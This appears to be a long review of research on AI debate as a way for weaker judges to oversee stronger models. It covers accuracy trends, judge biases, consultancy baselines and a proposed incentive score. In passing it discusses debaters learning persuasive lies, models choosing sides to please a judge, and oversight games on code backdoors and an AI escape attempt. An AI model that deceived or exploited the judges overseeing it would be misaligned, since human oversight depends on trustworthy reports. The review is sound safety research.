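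### The argument from the trend

When debate improves judge accuracy only slightly, its proponents can point to how accuracy changes as models get stronger. The gains measured today depend on current debaters and judges, and both will change. A developer who plans to supervise much stronger models needs a method that keeps working as they improve. Suppose one method starts at 85% accuracy and loses two percentage points for every 100 Elo points the models gain, while another starts at 75% and gains two percentage points. The second overtakes the first after 250 Elo points, although the first would score higher in a test run today.

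The direction of the trend also matters for training. A developer can always train debaters to win, because the judge's verdict determines who won. But on questions without known answers, the developer can't observe whether this training makes debaters more truthful. If better debaters lead judges to the truth more often in experiments on questions with known answers, the developer has some reason to think that training for wins also helps judges reach the truth on other questions. Michael, speaking in October 2024 about the Khan results, said the trend was evidence that "if we keep optimizing the stronger AI, we'll be in good shape."

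He qualified this claim in the same talk, saying that Khan's judge had been too easy for consultants to exploit and that Google DeepMind's experiments on other kinds of tasks had not produced similar results for debate. He also noted that the experiments had made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the aim is to train models that give accurate answers themselves.

The argument is right that, for a method meant for future models, the change in judge accuracy as debaters get stronger matters more than the initial accuracy. Critics can also test the argument, since flat or falling accuracy would count against debate. But a rising trend supports debate only if its cause will still be present when the models are stronger and the questions are harder.

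### What could produce the trend

The result may be circular. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo selected the most persuasive arguments, rated the debaters and gave the verdicts used to calculate accuracy. A debater could have earned a high rating because its arguments suited this one model's biases. The researchers found that the model tended to favor longer arguments, even when they were worse, and that its verdict could depend on which answer came first. They limited the length of arguments and ran each judgment twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, which reduces these two biases but may leave others.

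The circularity is only partial, because the ratings did not use the correct answers. A debater could therefore have risen in the ratings without making the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to higher accuracy when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges, so the trend is not specific to GPT-4-Turbo. But these models may share some weaknesses, and debaters selected to persuade one judge could exploit the same weakness in another.

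The models' honesty training is harder to rule out. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers rewrote the prompts and used the most plausible wrong answers to reduce this, but they acknowledged that debate might work less well with deceptive models. If the more capable models had also received more thorough honesty training, the correct side's advantage could have grown with skill for that reason alone.

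Two findings count against this explanation. The consultants had the same honesty training, but it did not stop selection for persuasiveness from improving their lies more than their true arguments. And in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy still rose even though every debater started from the same small model and differed only in how far it had trained to win. That training was fairly light, though: two rounds of DPO on 1,252 questions each may not have been enough for the debaters to find the most effective lies. Reinforcement-learning runs in 2026 trained debaters further.

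Some of the rise in accuracy may have come from better quoting, which is a simpler explanation than honesty. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters invented fewer quotations and used longer, more reliable passages. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted. A judge that has not read the story will do better when it sees more of the relevant text.

Khan and colleagues tested this by changing what the debaters could send to the judge. Accuracy was highest when the judge saw only quotations, lower when it saw quotations with arguments, and lowest when it saw only arguments. The arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Similarly, in the first human experiment by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped people but adding arguments did not. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find them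 more natural to read.

A debater that learns to find good evidence by trying to win has learned a useful skill. In fields such as law and history, a judge may often need little more than the right passage from a source. But longer quotations from a proof won't much help a judge who can't follow it. The trend on QuALITY is a reason to expect improvement where debaters can show the judge short pieces of evidence that settle the question. It gives much less reason to expect improvement where the judge has all the evidence but lacks the ability to reason about it, and the Google DeepMind study found a weaker trend on such tasks.

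### When the debaters outgrow the judge

Neither of the main results used a judge that was generally less capable than its debaters. Khan's best debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge. Arnesen's judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model, and the debaters were far smaller models. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read the story.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used 13 models of varying strength as both judges and debaters, and calculated separate Elo ratings for the two roles. The judge's side won if the judge chose the correct answer, and the debaters' side won if it chose the wrong one. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one.

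More capable models were better judges on three of four sets of questions, including QuALITY, but were no better or worse than weaker models at leading a judge to the wrong answer. On the fourth set, capability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues consider the result for debaters promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive models.

The flat line does not confirm the slope that Khan and colleagues found, so it does not support the argument from the trend. If stronger debaters led a given judge towards the truth, their ratings when arguing for the wrong answer should have fallen. However, the experiment used only 20 questions from each set and prompted the models without training them, so it could easily have missed a modest slope.

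Engels and colleagues then estimated how well oversight would work across a large gap. They considered a chain in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each give a 73% chance overall. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail, so the researchers looked for the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

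Their estimates generally fall as the gap between the first supervisor and the final model grows. At 400 Elo points, a gap at which people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, they put the chance of success with debate at 51.7%. A judge who flips a coin succeeds 50% of the time, so debate gave the supervisor almost no help at this gap. The estimates for the other three games ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. Those games were Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, a search for a backdoor in computer code, and a simulation of an AI system's attempt to escape. Their lower scores are not directly comparable with debate's, because random play in them almost never wins.

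The exact figure is unreliable because the models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena. A gap of 400 lies outside the data, so the estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue straight. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, well below current models. The slopes are more informative. The debaters' line is nearly flat while the judges' line rises, so a wide gap hurts mainly because the judge is weak, and improving the judge should help more than improving the debaters.

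Khan and colleagues' results with weaker judges support the same conclusion. Stronger debaters still raised the accuracy of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is the best evidence that the trend can hold when the judge is somewhat less capable than the debaters. But both judges were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo at every level of debater skill. The weaker judges also did worse in longer debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. A developer with a weak judge might therefore have to end debates early, when the honest debater has had only one chance to answer a lie.

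## Google DeepMind's nine-task study with weak model judges

In the QuALITY experiments, the judge was weaker mainly because it hadn't read the story. A person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in both situations, and their results are the main source of the view that debate brings only small gains. When the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, three of four judges were more accurate with a debate than alone. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate made one judge slightly more accurate and two less accurate, with no clear effect on the fourth.

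### Nine tasks and four judges

The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine tests and gave every question two possible answers.

| Type of task | Tests | Why the judge might need help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation | It can't see the text |
| Text, nothing hidden | MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (school mathematics, answered in code); PrOntoQA (logic puzzles); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods); GPQA (very hard science questions) | It may reason less well or know less |
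| Images, nothing hidden | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | It may misread the picture or the question |

The researchers included GPQA twice to compare the two kinds of handicap on the same questions. In the hidden-passage version, the debaters also received an expert's explanation of the correct answer. For the logic puzzles, the researchers made each wrong answer by negating the statements in a correct chain of reasoning, so that "is" became "is not".

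Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, did all the debating in the main experiments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. All four are far behind the models of late 2026, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact figures. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so the image task had no judge weaker than the debaters.

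The two debaters wrote at the same time for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Each debater wrote four versions of every turn, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. In assigned consultancy, the judge questioned a single consultant, a copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers ran every question twice so that the consultant defended each answer once. They compared debate and consultancy with direct judging and, on the hidden-passage tasks, with a judge who could read the passage.

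### Results by type of task

Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task. Kenton and colleagues are inconsistent about the images, where they call consultancy significantly worse in their main text but report no low p-value for the gap in an appendix. The comparison with direct judging is less favourable:

| Judge | Hidden passage | Text, nothing hidden | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
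| Gemma 7B | No better | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The first column compares debate to a judge who can't see the passage. Every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the passage itself. A debate about a document is therefore useful only if the judge can't read the document, perhaps because it is too long or technical.

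Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that debate "always led to more accuracy" in this study, which is true compared with assigned consultancy but not with direct judging.

The p-values come from a permutation test. Kenton and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between two methods, then randomly shuffled which result belonged to which method on each question. They repeated the shuffle 10,000 times and counted how often it produced a difference as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5 on the text tasks, this happened 3.7% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but a standard correction for testing four judges lowers the threshold to 1.25%, so the result is weak evidence that debate helped.

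The result for Gemini 1.0 Pro is also weak evidence that debate didn't help. The five text tasks had 640 questions in total, so the score of a judge that is right about 75% of the time has a margin of error of more than three percentage points. A test of this size could miss a gain of one or two points.

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its results are weak evidence about supervising a stronger model. Going by the two judges they weighted most, debate has "either small or no benefit" over direct judging when the judge can see everything the debaters can.

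Setting aside Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge is reasonable because it is as capable as the debaters. A judge that can already work out the answer has little to gain from the honest debater and may be misled by the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues had found something similar when they tried debate outside QuALITY with a judge equal to the debaters.

Gemma 7B's results are harder to dismiss, because it had the widest gap in ability to the debaters, and debate is meant for wide gaps. It gained nothing on the hidden-passage tasks and lost accuracy on the text tasks. Perhaps Gemma 7B was just poor at reading long transcripts, and a person with an equally wide gap to the debaters might do much better. But the study offers no evidence of that, and the two remaining judges were roughly equal in ability, so it can't show how debate's benefit changes as the gap widens.

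### More rounds, better arguments and the judge's own reasoning

If debate works as Irving and colleagues expected, longer debates should help, because the honest debater has more chances to expose a lie. The researchers cut the debates from three rounds to one, which left no chance to reply, and found no significant effect on accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also found that replies added little on QuALITY.

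To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater had argued badly. The judge often reached the wrong verdict on these puzzles even though the losing debater had found the flaw in the opponent's argument.

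The other 12 debates were about TruthfulQA questions, and their causes were more varied:

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | Debates |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 2 |
| The judge was inattentive and considered only part of the question | 2 |
| The judge made a logical error | 1 |
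| The judge needed outside information to decide | 1 |

Better questions might eliminate half of these failures, but questions outside a test are often ambiguous too. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a related objection in Quanta Magazine. She pointed out that the debate experiments used questions with clearly right and wrong answers, while many real questions need nuance.

Choosing the best of four arguments didn't noticeably improve accuracy either. It did seem to raise the debater's Elo rating, so the judge found the chosen arguments more persuasive without getting more answers right. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for training, since picking the most persuasive argument is a simple way to approximate training a debater to persuade. They said the same about the result for extra rounds, but added that trained debaters might learn to use them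 better. The best-of-four evidence is limited because four arguments give a debater little to choose from, whereas Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters chose from 16.

Showing the judge six worked examples did not significantly improve its accuracy. Letting the second debater see the first one's latest argument before replying also made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge relied on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

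### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

Debate's most consistent success in the study was beating assigned consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues themselves called a weak baseline. A few months earlier, Roger had explained in *Open consultancy* why debate should almost always win this comparison. Assigned consultancy is like a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so Roger thought it could do better than debate only if irrelevant material in the extra argument distracted the debate's judge.

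Kenton gave much the same reason for expecting debate to win when he told Quanta Magazine that a judge who sees both sides should be better informed. But if the result comes from showing the judge both sides, it is not evidence that opposing debaters expose each other's lies. Two people who had never read each other's arguments could have produced it, as Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy nearly did.

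On the text tasks, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged more accurately alone than with a debate, and more accurately with a debate than with assigned consultancy.

One of the researchers behind the earlier human experiments defended assigned consultancy as a baseline in a reply to *Open consultancy*. Under open consultancy, a judge can score well without supervising the consultant, just by agreeing with one that is usually right. Assigning the answer at random removes this shortcut, so any accuracy above 50% must come from what the judge learned from the arguments. Debate and consultancy also then have the same starting point, which makes it easier to see which one gives the judge more information. The researcher had never meant assigned consultancy for practical use.

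Roger accepted this and separated two questions that experiments on debate can answer. The first is whether a change to the debate format improves it, and assigned consultancy can help find faults there. The second is how to get correct answers from an untrusted expert, which calls for comparing debate with the best alternative. Kenton and colleagues' study mostly addresses the second question, since its purpose was to find out whether weak judges can supervise strong models, so debate's win over assigned consultancy matters little here.

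### How open consultancy could beat debate

Roger also argued that open consultancy might be better than debate in some circumstances, if the consultant has learned to be as convincing as possible. In one of his examples, true arguments are on average two points more persuasive than false ones on some scale, but the judge's reaction to any argument varies unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a debate, the argument the judge finds more persuasive wins, so the true one wins only about 53% of the time. A consultant can't predict the judge's reaction, so its best choice is always to argue for the truth, and open consultancy would give the right answer every time.

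The example takes the consultant's choice as the final answer and uses the judge's ratings only to train the consultant. Averaging over many ratings cancels out the noise. The example also assumes that an argument is equally persuasive with or without the opposing argument beside it. Roger admitted that this assumption was somewhat unrealistic, and a critic rejected it.

Open consultancy may also have an advantage on questions that need a long calculation. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then argue for the answer it gets. A debater with an assigned answer doesn't have this reason to calculate honestly, because half the time the result would support its opponent.

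Debate can have both advantages too, however. The defender of the assigned baseline pointed out that training through debate should also teach a model which answers are likely to win, so that it chooses its answer before the debate begins. This is close to Irving and colleagues' original proposal. Roger agreed and suggested a similar method, in which a model learns to predict who would win a debate and developers use its prediction as the answer. A fair comparison would therefore let both the consultant and the debater choose their answers.

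### When the model chose its own answer

Kenton and colleagues made a version of this comparison without running new debates. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then went back to the existing transcripts. For their version of open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the consultant had defended the model's answer. For "open debate", they labelled the debater who had defended the model's answer in each transcript as the protagonist. The opponent always defended the other answer.

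The model's own answers were right on 88% of hidden-passage questions, 84% of text questions and 71% of image questions. Judges accepted them at least as often from a lone consultant as from a protagonist who faced an opponent. What happened next depended on whether the model was right:

| | Model chose the right answer | Model chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | Judge accuracy high | Judge accuracy low |
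| Open debate | A little lower than in open consultancy | Much higher than in open consultancy |

A judge facing a consultant was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In a debate, with an opponent present, the judge caught many more mistakes but also rejected some correct answers. Since the model was usually right, the losses could outweigh the gains. The hidden-passage tasks had 88 right answers for every 12 wrong ones, so for each percentage point of accuracy that debate lost on the right answers, it had to gain more than seven on the wrong ones to break even. Debate gained less than that, and open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall. On the text and image tasks, the strongest judge was roughly as accurate with either method, but weaker judges did better with consultancy.

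Kenton and colleagues corrected their plots of these results in July 2024, after Roger's comments on their forum post prompted them to look for bugs. The correction mainly raised the reported accuracy of open consultancy, and it made debate look worse on overall accuracy.

For training, overall judge accuracy may be the wrong measure here. Suppose a model is right on 88% of questions. A judge who accepts 90% of a lone consultant's answers, right or wrong, is correct on 80.4% of questions. In a debate, the same judge is correct on 80% of the questions the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, or 77.6% overall. Consultancy is more accurate, but it rewards wrong answers as often as right ones, so the model gains nothing by correcting its mistakes. In debate, a model arguing for a wrong answer wins 40% of the time and would win 60% if it argued for the other answer, so training rewards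 it for correcting the mistake.

The figures in this example are invented, and the conclusion depends on the 60%. Even if debate does much better than consultancy on the questions that the model gets wrong, it still rewards the mistakes, though less strongly, when the judge is right less than half the time on those questions. They are also likely to be the hardest questions, which Kenton and colleagues suggested is why judges did worse when an open consultant chose the wrong answer than when the researchers assigned it.

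Roger was not surprised that open consultancy did badly when the model was mistaken. In his comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, he described it as a way to find out what a model believes that can't catch the model's honest errors. The experiment also couldn't show whether training to be convincing would keep a consultant honest, which was his main question. The researchers took the model's plain answer as its choice, so it couldn't choose a false answer because it was easier to defend. High accuracy under open consultancy may therefore reflect only trust in a model that was already honest.

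### A weaker trend outside QuALITY

Khan and colleagues had found that judges reached more accurate verdicts on QuALITY when the debaters were stronger. To see whether this held elsewhere, Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters: the four judge models, each using its first attempt at an argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four attempts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the debates, which had one round. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from the results, on a scale where a 100-point lead means a 61% chance of winning instead of 64%.

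All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On the hidden-passage tasks, judges were also more accurate when the debaters were stronger, and the advantage of the correct side appeared to grow slightly with skill. On the text tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, accuracy varied less, and greater skill did not clearly favour the truth. The results were broadly similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge.

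Kenton and colleagues called the trend a weakly positive sign and doubted that Khan's result would generalise reliably beyond QuALITY. They suggested that judges depend more on debaters who have information the judges can't get elsewhere. This supports the view that much of the trend on QuALITY came from better quoting. When the judge already has all the information, the debater has to improve the judge's reasoning, and the benefit of more skilled debaters was hard to detect in those tasks.

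Five debaters are too few to rule out a modest trend, though, and debates without replies gave the stronger ones no chance to show any advantage in rebuttal. The ratings may also have been biased. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspected that the judges preferred arguments from other Gemini models.

### The evidence that would have been convincing

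Kenton and colleagues said that strong evidence for debate would be judges doing significantly better with a debate than alone, and ideally as well as a judge who can read the hidden passage. They wrote that "we see neither". This is a little harsh, because most judges did do better with a debate than alone on the hidden-passage tasks. But that improvement mostly shows that quotations help someone who hasn't read the text. They did not find a clear advantage for debate on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

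The researchers remained optimistic, and gave several reasons why the experiment might have underestimated debate. The easiest to test is that nobody had trained the judges to judge. Developers train and test models on question answering, so models are better prepared for direct judging than for judging a debate. The logic puzzles support this explanation, since the judge often didn't use the decisive rebuttal it had been given. Judges also favored one answer position more strongly in debates than in the other formats. Kenton told Quanta Magazine that irrelevant details, such as who has the last word, can affect a model's verdict and might explain why debate sometimes fails to beat simple baselines.

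To test this, researchers could train a judge on debates about questions with known answers and see whether, on new questions, it beats a judge who works alone. For a fair comparison, the judge who works alone would need training on the same questions. Radhakrishnan had already done something like this on QuALITY, where training helped the judge who read arguments much more than the judge who didn't. The missing experiment was on mathematics or logic, where the judge who works alone also has enough information to learn from.

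The researchers also noted that they hadn't trained any debaters. They proposed training them by self-play, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, and hoped that both the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy would rise. This prediction is clear and testable, and the null result for best-of-four is only a small reason to doubt it.

The models' honesty training, on the other hand, may have made debate look better than it is. Repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful would show how much of the honest side's advantage came from that training. If the advantage shrank, some of the accuracy credited to debate would have come from honesty the models already had, when debate is supposed to produce that honesty itself.

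The hardest reply to test is that prompting results matter less than the equilibrium that training would produce. Even if debate and direct judging are equally accurate today, that may change once models are trained against the judge, because only a debater faces an opponent with a reason to expose its tricks. The relevant comparison is therefore between models trained with debate and models trained with direct judging, and the same team ran an experiment of this kind in 2026.

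Even such an experiment may not settle the matter. If dishonest debaters win after a long training run, a proponent can blame unfinished training or a weak judge, and if honest debaters win, a critic can say that the dishonest ones hadn't yet found the best lies. One critic, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, cared less about higher benchmark scores than about when debate would fail catastrophically and how to predict it. Another commenter thought researchers could partly check this by training models to sabotage research in a field similar to AI safety while using debate and other safeguards to try to stop them. This would measure how well debate works against an opponent trying to defeat it, which none of the nine tasks did.

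## A proposal to score the incentive instead of the judge

Kenton and colleagues treated judge accuracy as an imperfect guide to how debate would work in training, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call it the wrong measure. They propose measuring the agent score difference, which is how much more reward a model gets for arguing the truth than for arguing a falsehood. They presented the idea at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, along with a small experiment in which debate scored highest.

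The same project had earlier measured accuracy, with disappointing results. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, a forum post from August 2024, used 100 problems from GSM8K, one of the tests in Kenton and colleagues' study. Four judge models read one-round debates between seven other models or versions of themselves. Debate didn't consistently beat direct judging and only slightly beat assigned consultancy. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. A new measure proposed after such a result needs careful checking, but the main argument for it doesn't depend on how well debate performed.

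### A judge who believes everything

The argument starts with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always accepts it with complete confidence. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, choose which answer to defend on some GSM8K problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who accepted all of those answers would also be right more than 90% of the time.

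But this judge isn't supervising the model, because the model gets the same reward for an incorrect answer as for a correct one. By contrast, in a debate where the judge assigns 80% probability to the true answer, the model gets a reward of 0.8 for arguing for the true answer and 0.2 for arguing for the false one.

OpenTrust doesn't teach a model to lie, so a model that starts out 90% accurate could stay that way, but nothing in the reward keeps it accurate. If the developer also gives a small bonus for agreeable answers, a false answer that is agreeable gets more reward than a true one that isn't.

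Real judges can come close to OpenTrust, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' study of open consultancy. The researchers warned that training on such verdicts could amplify a model's mistakes.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object that results from open consultancy depend on the habits of current models, which future models may not share. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) give some support to this concern in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They recorded where four models stood on 145 moral and opinion questions, then asked each model which side it would rather defend. The models often switched sides when given a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with their position, but rarely did without it. Their choice of side therefore depended on whom they had to persuade, though they weren't necessarily abandoning facts, since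 the questions had no agreed right answers.

OpenTrust is a good argument against evaluating a training method by judge accuracy when the model picks its own answer. It is a much weaker argument against most of the debate experiments that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticise, because those experiments assigned the answers, so blind trust had no advantage.

### How the score works

To calculate the agent score difference, an experimenter runs the same question twice. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for the false one. Let *t* be the judge's belief in the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *f* the judge's belief in the false answer after the model has argued for that. The logarithmic form of the score is:

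log *t* − log *f*

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the score is zero.

Logarithms cause trouble when a judge gives an answer no chance at all, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore used a form based on the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a set of probabilities and the outcome:

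−[(*t* − 1)² + *f*²] + [*t*² + (*f* − 1)²]

Multiplying out the brackets gives −*t*² + 2*t* − 1 − *f*² + *t*² + *f*² − 2*f* + 1. The squares and the ones cancel, leaving 2*t* − 2*f*, or:

2(*t* − *f*)

The Brier form is therefore twice the gap between the two beliefs. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, it is 0.4. It ranges from −2, when the judge believes only lies, to 2, when the judge believes only the truth.

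The two forms can rank methods differently. If a more sceptical judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.2 and the lying one with probability 0.1, the logarithmic score rises from 0.29 to 0.69 because the judge is now twice as likely to believe the truth as the lie. The Brier score falls from 0.4 to 0.2 because the gap between the two probabilities is smaller. The developer's choice of reward determines which form describes the incentive a model would face in training.

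### The same information on a different scale

When a model debates an identical copy of itself and both speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy the experimenter is scoring. If the judge assigns 85% probability to the true answer, the copy arguing for it gets *t* = 0.85 and the copy arguing for the false answer gets *f* = 0.15. Since *f* is always 1 − *t*, the Brier score becomes 4*t* − 2 and the logarithmic score becomes the judge's log-odds for the true answer. Both scores therefore depend only on the judge's belief in the true answer.

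Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is equivalent to a judge score in this case, which is common in debate research. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, defines judge accuracy as accuracy on debates between two identical copies of a debater. In such experiments, judge accuracy and the incentive score use nearly the same information, but the incentive score takes the judge's confidence into account, while accuracy counts a 51% belief in the truth the same as a 99% belief.

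The Brier form has a similar relationship to judge belief even without an opponent. When the model argues for the false answer, the judge's belief in the true one is 1 − *f*. The judge's average belief in the truth over the two runs, *m*, is therefore (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2. Rearranging gives:

2(*t* − *f*) = 4*m* − 2

An experimenter gets exactly this average by assigning the answer at random and recording how strongly the judge believes the truth. For assigned consultancy, the Brier form therefore also measures the judge's performance, but on a different scale. This undercuts the researchers' claim that their metric and the old one measure different things for consultancy. The two do measure different things in the logarithmic form, and in either form when the consultant chooses its own answer.

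### Debate on 100 mathematics problems

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues again took 100 GSM8K problems for their own experiment and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong solution to each. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did all the judging without a calculator.

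The calculator was supposed to give the debaters a new kind of advantage over the judge, but it probably mattered little, because a calculator can't show that someone has misunderstood the question. The instructions for writing wrong solutions called for conceptual errors of this kind, such as subtracting the wrong way round, since a debater with a calculator would rarely get the arithmetic wrong.

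The experiment compared debate with three other methods. In direct judging, the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave its own probabilities, and the experimenters scored the model by how much the judge already agreed with it. In a method they called Propaganda, the judge read one argument for one side, as a rough imitation of ordinary RLHF. In consultancy, the judge could also question the model. The last column of this table applies the formula above to the published scores.

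| Method | Agent score difference | Average belief in the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous, two turns | 1.383 | 84.6% |
| Debate, simultaneous, four turns | 1.423 | 85.6% |
| Debate, sequential, two turns | 1.387 | 84.7% |
| Debate, sequential, four turns | 1.366 | 84.2% |
| Direct judging | 1.235 | 80.9% |
| One-sided argument | 1.229 | 80.7% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 57.1% to 59.2% |

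Debate scored highest, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that it significantly outperforms the alternatives. Its lead over consultancy is very large, but compared with direct judging, it raised the judge's average belief in the true answer by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Similarly small gains had made critics doubt debate, and expressing this one as an incentive doesn't make it larger.

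The judge already gave the true answer 81% without help, so there were only 19 points left to gain, and debate gained between a sixth and a quarter of them. But the comparison may overstate debate's benefit, because the prompt asked the judge to reply with only the symbol of its chosen option, which left it no room to work through the problem. A judge who could write out the steps might do considerably better alone on school mathematics.

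The sample is too small to show whether a difference of this size is real. On 100 problems, the judge would gain four points by switching from certainty in the wrong answer to certainty in the right one on four of them. Testing five debaters on the same problems doesn't make up for so few problems. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment "small and demonstrative" and want to see more questions, judges and debaters.

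They also calculated how close the judge's probabilities came to the truth, weighting the two runs by how often a model seeking reward would choose each side. Debate again came first, followed by direct judging, one-sided argument and consultancy. In their own experiment, this measure of the judge's performance thus ranked the four kinds of method in the same order as the measure of incentives.

One claimed advantage of the new score is that it allows a fair comparison with direct judging when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. That information gap is part of the weak-baseline objection, and the formula doesn't remove it. A judge who can't see a story and guesses at 50% scores zero, and if quotations raise its belief in the truth to 75%, debate scores 1. Still, a developer who wants to train a model may not care whether the better reward comes from new information or better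 reasoning, so the comparison makes more sense for training than for finding out whether arguments help a judge think.

### What changes for consultancy

The new measure matters most when a consultant chooses its own answer. Suppose a judge believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.9 and a lying one with probability 0.725. The gap is 17.5 points, for a Brier score of 0.35, which is within the range GPT-4o mini produced. If the consultant chooses the true answer 90% of the time, the judge's average belief in the truth is about 84%, as high as in the debates. If the experimenters assign the answer, the average falls to 59%. The judge is equally gullible in both cases, and the agent score difference stays at 0.35.

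This makes the score useful for comparing methods across models with different levels of honesty. Kenton and colleagues had earlier used a partly similar measure, with separate Elo ratings for debaters arguing correct and incorrect answers. But those ratings came from contests between debaters, so they can't be calculated for a consultant, who has no opponent. The agent score difference can be calculated for both debate and consultancy because it needs only a judge's response to each side.

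The very low scores for consultancy are harder to interpret. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, since consultancy did much worse than a single argument that the judge couldn't question. But the two methods also used different prompts. The consultant's prompt said that the correctness of its arguments didn't matter and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The model writing a one-sided argument got the same prompt as the debaters, which said that an opponent would argue for the other answer. Expecting an opponent may have made it more careful. To isolate the effect of questioning, the experimenters would have to use the same prompt for both methods.

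The scores aren't unusual for a trusting judge, though. By Michael's account, Khan and colleagues' model judge believed its consultant about 90% of the time, so it could be right at most 60% of the time. That maximum corresponds to a score of 0.4 if the judge's verdicts count as full belief. All four versions of consultancy in the new experiment scored just below 0.4.

### When a high average still rewards lying

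Like judge accuracy, an average score can hide the questions on which a debater does better by lying. The average is 1.4 if the judge assigns 85% probability to the true answer on every question, but it is also 1.4 if the judge is certain and right on 85 questions out of 100 and certain and wrong on the other 15.

Suppose that in a consultancy the judge's belief is always 15 points higher when the consultant argues for the truth. The consultancy's score is only 0.3, but the consultant gets more reward for honesty on every question. A consultant that had fully learned to maximise its reward would always tell the truth, as Roger's argument for open consultancy predicts. The debate with 15 confident errors has a score more than four times as high, but a fully trained debater would lie on those 15 questions.

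The size of the difference still matters in practice. Rewards are noisy, and training may not pick up a small advantage for honesty, or another reward may outweigh it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues allow for this with a formula that predicts how often a model will argue for the truth when its agent score difference is *d*:

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*β*))

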